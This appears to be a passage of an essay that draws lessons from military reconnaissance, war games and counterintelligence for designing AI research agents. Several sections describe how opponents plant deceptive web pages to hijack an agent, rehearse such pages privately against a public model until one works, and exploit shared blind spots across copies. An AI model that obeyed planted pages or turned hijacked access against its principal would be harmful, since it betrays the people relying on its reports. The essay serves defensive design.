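Suppose all three directions are equally likely, and the alarm would detect an attack from them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, with no false alarms. If the alarm stays silent, the probabilities of the three directions become 20%, 35% and 45%. The defender should therefore give more attention to the direction it watched least. But the attacker can make the same calculation and predict this shift, so the defender has to plan for the attacker's response when it places its sensors.

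### What the games leave out

In all four board games, whatever a player sees is true. Fog can hide a bishop but never shows a false one, and a fight in Stratego always reveals the real ranks. Players can bluff only about what remains hidden. These games therefore test how well a program handles missing information, but not whether it would believe a web page planted to deceive it.

The games also have known rules. Ataraxos played 163 million training games in a simulator that followed Stratego's rules exactly, and Sokota and colleagues suggest using their method where people can build fast, accurate simulators. La Gatta and colleagues gave their pursuer details such as the evader's speed and shooting range. A research agent has no such simulator of the web, where a supplier can invent a form of interference the agent has never encountered.

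Every piece in these board games belongs to one of the two players, so attacking an unknown piece cannot harm a bystander. Stratego players can attack pieces just to identify them, but an agent that attacked websites for the same reason would damage legitimate ones.

In Stratego, a lost piece leaves the board, so a player who attacks the Marshal with a Scout loses only one weak piece. A hijacked agent, however, can go on using its principal's accounts and tools for the opponent. Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, is a little closer to this because captured pieces change sides. But shogi players see at once when a piece has changed sides, whereas a hijacked agent can keep sending reports that its principal trusts.

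## Military reconnaissance: its record and where the comparison fails

Unlike the players in those board games, an enemy in war can put up dummy tanks as well as hide real ones. Armies have argued for more than a century about whether scouts also need the means to fight. Analogies for the choice between scouting-only and combined-capability agents usually come from that argument.

### Hiding, fighting and blinding the enemy

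Stealthy scouts hide, watch and report, and shoot only to escape. Fighting for information means attacking, or threatening to attack, to make the enemy shoot, move or call for help, which reveals its position and strength. Counter-reconnaissance means finding the enemy's scouts and killing, capturing or misleading them.

Fighting can reveal things that watching can't, but only if the enemy reacts. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy holds a ridge. A hidden scout would notice a real defence 40% of the time, so if the scout sees nothing, the chance falls only to 38%. If the scouts fire at the ridge instead, and real defenders would fire back 80% of the time, silence lowers the chance to 17%. But disciplined defenders hold their fire. If they would fire back only 20% of the time, silence lowers the chance only to 44%, and the shots have given away the scouts' position.

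Armies also arm their scouts because they often have to protect the army from enemy scouts. The Marine Corps Association's *21st Century Reconnaissance* describes the purpose of this work, called counter-reconnaissance, as preventing the enemy from finding and exploiting weak points. In *Ignoring History*, Dooley (2006) argues against separating reconnaissance from counter-reconnaissance.

### A dispute that keeps returning

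The US Army has repeatedly changed its mind about whether to design reconnaissance units mainly to collect information or for a wider range of missions. The foreword to Cameron (2010), *To Fight or Not to Fight?*, describes "almost cyclic shifts" between the two. Other armies have been inconsistent too. *Manned, Armoured, Reconnaissance* notes that British armoured doctrine held for decades that scouts should not fight for information, and asks why the army then bought them a powerful fighting vehicle.

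Part of the explanation is that commanders use scouts for whatever the battle requires. Under American doctrine in the Second World War, mechanised cavalry was supposed to rely on stealth and avoid combat. But a US Army board later found that the larger cavalry groups in Europe had spent only about 3% of their time on pure reconnaissance, and most of the rest defending ground, guarding flanks and acting as reserves. McGrath (2008) likewise observes in *Scouts Out!* that commanders have often used reconnaissance units as ordinary combat troops. This is a good reason to arm such units, but it doesn't show that armed scouts gather more information.

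McGrath opens his conclusions by quoting the American general William Wallace, who said that "the lead unit is the recon unit". On this view, the unit in front will find the enemy, whether or not the army calls it a reconnaissance unit.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions. An article from the Government of Canada puts reconnaissance on a scale from "find" to "define". Light forces are better at finding an enemy, while defining it in detail usually means getting closer and taking more risk, so armoured forces tend to add weapons and armour. Goldsmith and Hodges (1987), in *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, divide the work in almost the opposite way. They expect cavalry to learn roughly which enemy units are where, fighting if necessary, and a battalion's own scouts to locate individual vehicles by stealth. Both can be right, because a scout with a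 night to crawl towards a stationary defender can get details that a scout facing a moving column could get only by fighting.

### Two campaigns

Cavalry did most of the scouting at the start of the First World War, and it had plenty of combat power. France and Germany sent whole cavalry divisions ahead of their armies. McGrath concludes that the cavalry mostly failed at reconnaissance in August 1914. The French cavalry concentrated on chasing the German cavalry, and both sides often met enemy forces unexpectedly.

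The consequences were worst in the Ardennes, a wooded region of southern Belgium. On 20 August, the French 9th Cavalry Division fought German troops there at Hamipré. Two days later, French infantry columns marched into the region through fog, expecting little opposition, and ran into a large German force. Across the whole front, about 27,000 French soldiers died that day. The infantry were surprised because the cavalry had used its weapons to fight other horsemen instead of getting past them to the German infantry behind. Aeroplanes soon took over most long-distance reconnaissance.

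Ninety years later, the US Army was planning reconnaissance units that would mostly watch. Its Modular Force design, introduced from 2003, assumed that modern sensors could collect from a distance information that soldiers once had to fight for. In *Trading the Saber for Stealth* (2005), a paper for the Association of the United States Army, Major Curtis Taylor reasoned that if sensors had greatly reduced uncertainty, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq should have provided overwhelming evidence of it. He did not think they had, and he criticised the design for relying so heavily on surveillance.

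One battle from the invasion of Iraq illustrates the problem. On 2 April 2003, an American armoured battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone captured a bridge over the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad. Marcone later said his only warning was of a single Iraqi brigade moving south from the airport. Early the next morning, three brigades attacked from different directions with at least 25 tanks and 70 armoured personnel carriers. His battalion, which had about 1,000 soldiers and 30 tanks, held the bridge.

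The tanks allowed the battalion to survive being surprised by the Iraqis, but they gave it no advance warning. An army has good reason to want that kind of protection, but an agent has no close equivalent. Being able to correct or block websites does not protect an agent that has already accepted a forged page as genuine.

Taylor also studied interviews with soldiers who took part in the invasion and, according to a synopsis from the bookseller Blackwell's, found that the fast pace of modern warfare worked against lightly armoured forces. Interviews about one short campaign are too little evidence to call this finding conclusive, as the synopsis does. The opponent was also much weaker than the invading army, so heavily armed scouts could survive clashes that might have destroyed them in another war.

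### What the National Training Center recorded

The best-known figures come from the National Training Center in California, where US Army units fight mock battles against a resident opposing force, using lasers instead of live ammunition. Goldsmith and Hodges, of the research organisation RAND, reviewed written accounts of 113 of these battles. They called reconnaissance good if the attacker knew the defender's positions and obstacles. The table covers the 96 battles in which they could tell whether it was good. A deliberate attack is one that the attacker had time to plan.

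| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Attacks | Won | Lost | Standoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing force | Good | 28 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposing force | Poor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Training units, deliberate attacks | Good | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Training units, deliberate attacks | Poor | 34 | 2 | 26 | 6 |
| Training units, other attacks | Good | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Training units, other attacks | Poor | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

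Training units won 9 of 13 attacks after good reconnaissance and 4 of 50 after poor reconnaissance. This difference is much too large to be due to chance, but it does not measure how much reconnaissance itself helped.

One problem is that the opposing force knew the ground and practised constantly. Rosenberger (1987) explains in *An Assessment of Reconnaissance and Counterreconnaissance Operations at the National Training Center* that the opposing force also had far more time to look. Before an advance to find the enemy, a training unit's scouts had about two hours to search an area 8–12 km wide and 12–20 km deep. The opposing force's scouts had 24 to 36 hours before its attacks. For these reasons, Goldsmith and Hodges warn against using their own figures to compare the two sides' skill.

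Comparing training units only with one another, and only in deliberate attacks, removes most of this problem. The units still won 7 of 11 attacks after good reconnaissance and 2 of 34 after poor reconnaissance. But well-run units may be better at both scouting and attacking. Goldsmith and Hodges reply that most units had both successes and failures, and that the opposing force showed the same pattern even though its general performance was steady. They accept that they cannot prove causation.

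The scoring could also have exaggerated the link. Goldsmith and Hodges judged the reconnaissance from accounts that also reported who had won, so knowing the result could have influenced their judgement. They had to infer the quality of the opposing force's reconnaissance from descriptions of the defenders' attempts to stop it.

Separate field observations by training staff show a similar pattern. In 8 of the 13 deliberate attacks where the reconnaissance plan was ready on time, the unit achieved the highest rating that any unit received. Units achieved that rating in 3 of the 27 attacks where the plan was late. Here too, a timely plan may partly be a sign of a well-organised unit.

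### Stealth or armour

Of the 248 scout vehicles that set out in 54 battles at the centre, the opposing force knocked out 122 and their own side another 20, a total of 57%. Goldsmith and Hodges estimated that if the vehicles had had no armour, the scouts would have lost only one more vehicle in every eight battles. Because the enemy's heavy weapons could destroy anything lighter than a tank, Goldsmith and Hodges concluded that the way to avoid losses was "stealth, not armor". They suggested that the Army try adding quieter wheeled vehicles.

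The opposing force's scouts already worked this way. They bypassed tempting targets to avoid revealing themselves, and experienced intelligence officers believed that most of their information came from small teams hiding in the hills. The mounted scouts sometimes attacked command posts and supply vehicles, but they could do both jobs because they attacked only after the reconnaissance was finished.

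Two of the opposing force's attacks show how quickly good information can go out of date. Before the first, its commander knew the positions of many of the defenders' vehicles but had not located half their tanks. He knew this, planned around it, and won. Before the second attack, hidden observers had located all the defending companies by mid-afternoon. Eight scout vehicles then went forward to add details, and the defenders destroyed all of them by one in the morning. The defenders had changed their positions in several important respects since the observers located them, and the attack largely failed. Goldsmith and Hodges caution that two battles are too few to establish which method of scouting works better.

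Commanders have not always accepted the case for stealth. McGrath describes an American division commander in the 1991 Gulf War who barred wheeled vehicles from entering Iraq until the campaign was over. *Heavy Brigade Offensive*, a 1997 monograph, reports that the Army had spent ten years improving its heavy brigades' ability to scout with better equipment, yet their commanders were not significantly more likely to get the information they needed in time. Betson, in *Reconnaissance and the Maneuver Brigade*, illustrates this problem with a brigade that is about to attack and still knows little about the enemy after two days of scouting, partly because some of its scouts died crossing open ground in daylight.

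### Drones and the end of many cavalry squadrons

Under the Modular Force design, every American combat brigade gained a cavalry squadron, a battalion-sized unit for reconnaissance and security. In 2024 the Army announced plans to remove many of those squadrons. Armoured brigades keep theirs, while lighter brigades are experimenting with smaller units that combine drones, electronic warfare, mortars and traditional scouts.

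Carrier, Christy and colleagues (2025), in *Reconnaissance and Security After ARSTRUC*, describe the results at an Army training centre in Germany, where they work. They report that brigades have lost expertise and have fewer anti-tank missiles to protect themselves or fight for information. They still expect the new tools to make brigades faster and harder to destroy, and they do not ask for the squadrons back. Freezing winter temperatures cut one type of drone's battery performance to less than 67% of what the manufacturer advertised, yet plans often assume that drones can watch around the clock in any weather. A drone also can't search for new enemies, follow a known one and check the effect of an attack all at once.

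Carrier and colleagues cite the Battle of Arracourt, fought in eastern France in September 1944, as a warning against relying on aircraft. Fog and bad weather limited American planes, so the US 4th Armored Division (which the article calls the 4th Infantry Division) had to track German tanks from the ground. The Americans had enough information to set up a strong defence and destroyed dozens of tanks. The example supports having more than one method of reconnaissance, but it does not show that the ground unit must be a cavalry squadron.

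The war in Ukraine offers evidence both for and against replacing traditional scout vehicles with drones. Since 2022, small drones have made it hard to move vehicles near the front without being seen and attacked, and scout vehicles can neither hide there easily nor fight their way through. But Ukraine surprised Russia by invading the Kursk region in August 2024, even though both armies had many drones. Sensors can show troops gathering without revealing what their commander intends. Soldiers have also used fog, buildings and woods to get past drones, and jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator.

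Removing scouts from armoured vehicles does not end the fight for information, which has continued in a brutal form in Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, two British defence analysts, described in 2023 how Russia sent poorly trained infantry forward to make Ukrainian defenders open fire, then shelled the positions this revealed. Both sides also conduct counter-reconnaissance, using small drones to bring down each other's reconnaissance drones.

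The record supports reconnaissance more strongly than it supports any one kind of scout. Armed cavalry failed in 1914, and lightly equipped observers did well in the Californian desert when they had a day or more to hide. The case for giving scouts combat power is strongest when an army must move too fast for them to watch patiently, or when they must also keep the enemy's scouts away.

### Two other uses of "scout" and "soldier"

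"Scout" and "soldier" also describe people's attitudes to evidence. In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Julia Galef encourages readers to try to see things as they are, like a scout, instead of defending what they already believe, like a soldier. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has replied that scouts need soldiers, because findings achieve little unless somebody fights for them. Galef's argument about human reasoning and Elmore's about advocacy don't help designers decide which tools to give an agent, because an agent could have Galef's scout mindset and still have the tools to take down a website.

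### Enemies and bystanders

In a conventional war, an army usually knows who the enemy is, even if it does not know where. An agent can often find a source easily without knowing who is behind it. In a dispute with a supplier, for example, it can find a distributor's catalogue in seconds but can't tell whether the supplier controls it, and most of the pages it reads belong to people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

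In the California battles, about one in seven of the scout vehicles lost was destroyed by its own side, even though every vehicle belonged to one of two armies and the soldiers had trained to tell them apart. An agent that attacks suspicious sources has much less information for telling which ones are hostile.

A closer military comparison is a campaign against insurgents who live among civilians. Cameron's last chapter before the conclusion covers the war in Iraq after the invasion, when American cavalry spent much of its time patrolling, running checkpoints and meeting local leaders. Firing at a suspicious house there to see who fires back would endanger the people the soldiers were supposed to protect and might turn others against the soldiers. Soldiers learned more when residents trusted them enough to talk. Similarly, an agent that files careless fraud reports could lose the cooperation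 of honest sources.

### Capture

When an enemy captures a scout, the army loses a source of information. It usually notices the loss because the patrol stops reporting or doesn't return. The enemy may learn something from the prisoner or find a map, but it can't use the scout's vehicle to give orders at headquarters in the commander's name.

A hijacked agent, by contrast, may keep its access and report as usual, so the vehicle maker may not know that it needs to replace the agent, even though it can do so in minutes.

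The usual argument for arming scouts reverses for agents. A machine gun may help a scout escape capture, but an agent's power to file complaints or block pages does nothing to stop a hijacking and makes one more harmful. The agent's equivalent of armour is protection that keeps hostile text away from its tools, such as a quarantined reader or a limit on where the agent can send data. A scouting-only agent can have all of that protection, so the military case for protecting scouts supports isolation and restricted permissions, not powers to contest.

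A scouting-only agent is also not necessarily stealthy. It can identify itself to every website and still have no tools for contesting. RAND's finding about stealth concerns how to avoid being shot, so it doesn't directly support taking those tools away from agents.

### Rehearsal and identical copies

An enemy can study an army's manuals and past battles, but it can't practise against an exact copy of the scout platoon it will meet. If an agent runs on a publicly available model, an opponent can test a planted page against that model thousands of times in private. If each version of the page has a 1% chance of deceiving the model, an opponent who tries 500 different versions has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and needs to publish only that one.

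The opponent's copy of the agent may differ from the one it later meets, which could have other instructions, another search tool or separate checks. Models also give varying answers, so a page that fooled the agent once may fail the next time. The defender can rehearse too. American units train against an opposing force in California so that they can make their mistakes there first, and a developer can hire people to attack an agent before releasing it. But the opponent can wait until after the release and then look for whatever the rehearsals missed.

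Identical agents also make the same mistakes. If five scouts each have a 10% chance of missing an ambush, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. Five copies of one model that share a blind spot may all miss it 10% of the time, so sending more copies adds little.

Armies have this weakness too, since their soldiers learn from the same books, but it is milder because people with the same training still differ in experience and temperament. Goldsmith and Hodges found that many battalions made little use of units other than their scouts for reconnaissance, and that the field manuals gave almost no guidance on using other units this way.

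Copying also has the advantage of preserving skill. Carrier and colleagues quote a 2016 Army study's warning that reconnaissance skill takes generations to build and that an army can lose it in a decade or less. This is one of the best arguments for keeping specialised units even in peacetime, but it hardly applies to agents, since a developer can store a working model and correct every copy at once.

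### Law and time

The law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters and military equipment, but they must distinguish fighters from civilians. They may use decoys and camouflage, but they may not kill by pretending to surrender or to be medical staff. A soldier who follows these rules does not commit a crime by taking part in the fighting.

Agents get no such permission. Civil and criminal law on access, fraud and defamation still applies when a website's owner is lying, and the vehicle maker has no wartime powers against its supplier. In peacetime, public bodies with legal power to search a laboratory or seize its records resemble the armed scout more than a private agent does. Reporting suspicions to one of them may be the nearest lawful equivalent of calling for support.

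The strongest military argument for giving reconnaissance units combat power also depends on urgency. An armoured column that stops to watch a ridge for a day may lose its chance to advance, but a buyer of brake parts can usually wait. The argument applies better to tasks such as stopping a fraud in progress, where a late answer is useless, but even there speed doesn't help the agent determine which sources are honest.

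### What carries over

Forcing an opponent to respond can reveal something that watching alone would not, and it does not always require an attack. In May 1942, American codebreakers could read parts of Japanese naval messages about a planned attack on a place called "AF". They suspected that AF was Midway, an island in the Pacific, and had the base there send an uncoded radio message saying that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of fresh water. The Americans had confirmed the target by provoking a reaction whose meaning they knew in advance.

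This is closer to probing than to contesting. An agent probes when, for example, it asks the laboratory for a photograph with a fresh random number. The military evidence for fighting for information therefore partly supports using a scout that can ask well-designed questions. It gives less support for powers such as disabling a website, which usually produces no informative reply.

A report should also record when its information was gathered, because accurate information can go out of date. The attacker that lost track of the defenders' overnight moves had accurate reports from the afternoon. An agent should likewise check, just before reporting, whether the laboratory has replaced its listing since the first visit. The agent should investigate a late change rather than automatically accept the newer version, because late falsehoods were the most successful in the experiments by Zhu and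 colleagues.

Reconnaissance benefits from combining sources that fail for different reasons. Fog that grounds aircraft may still let a ground patrol see, and cold that drains a drone's battery does not affect a prisoner's answers. For an agent, reading one website and telephoning the laboratory is a better safeguard than reading ten more websites, because an opponent who can plant web pages may not control who answers the phone.

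Rosenberger recommends telling scouts exactly where to look and what the commander needs to know, instead of ordering them to search an area. This suits agents well. He also favours "reconnaissance-pull", in which the army changes its route as scouts find gaps in the defence, instead of forcing its way along a route chosen in advance. An agent that follows new leads does something similar. But a defender can leave a gap open as a trap, and agenda seeding works on the same principle.

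### Counterintelligence as a closer comparison

Counterintelligence is the work of finding and defeating an opponent's spies and deceptions. In some ways it fits the agent's problem better than reconnaissance does. Its practitioners work among people who are mostly innocent, and they expect that an opponent may control a source they trust.

In March 1942, German officers in the occupied Netherlands captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator working for British intelligence, and made him keep transmitting. He left out the security check that was supposed to prove he was free, but his controllers in London carried on as if nothing was wrong. Over more than a year, London sent about 50 more agents into German hands. When two of them escaped, the Germans used a captured radio to tell London that the pair now worked for the Gestapo, and the British locked them up when they reached England.

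This case is much closer to a hijacking than the loss of a scout is. The radio still worked, the reports looked normal, and the Germans used London's trust in the radio to discredit people who knew the truth. A security check was also useless when nobody acted on a message that lacked it. For an AI agent, software outside the model should decide how to respond to a failed check, for example by suspending the agent's access every time.

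During the Second World War, Britain took control of German spies in Britain and used them to send false reports, including about where the Allies would land in France in 1944. British codebreakers read German messages to find out whether the Germans believed the reports, so the deceivers could adjust their story. A supplier that plants pages and can also see an AI agent's queries would have much the same advantage.

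Counterintelligence officers also trace leaks by giving each suspect a slightly different version of a document and seeing which version the opponent uses. A vehicle maker that suspected a search provider of leaking its queries could search for a different invented part number with each provider. If a page praising one of those part numbers appeared, the vehicle maker would have good evidence of which provider's queries were leaking. This works only if the opponent acts on what it learns, and a clever one might wait.

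The evidence from counterintelligence has serious limits. The best-known cases are a small selection, because agencies keep many successes secret and may never discover some of their failures. Counterintelligence also relies on methods that a company lacks, such as arrest and long surveillance, and on human motives, such as fear or money, that have no clear counterpart in a hijacked model.

The military comparison can also teach too much suspicion. In 1961 a Soviet intelligence officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, defected to the United States and warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. When another officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted Golitsyn, some CIA officers took this as a sign that Nosenko was false. The agency confined him for more than three years before it accepted him as genuine, and some of the officers involved never did. Under Golitsyn's theory,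 any defector who contradicted him became evidence that he was right. An agent that lets one source decide which others are lying can make the same mistake, so it should confirm an accusation independently before giving the accused source less weight.
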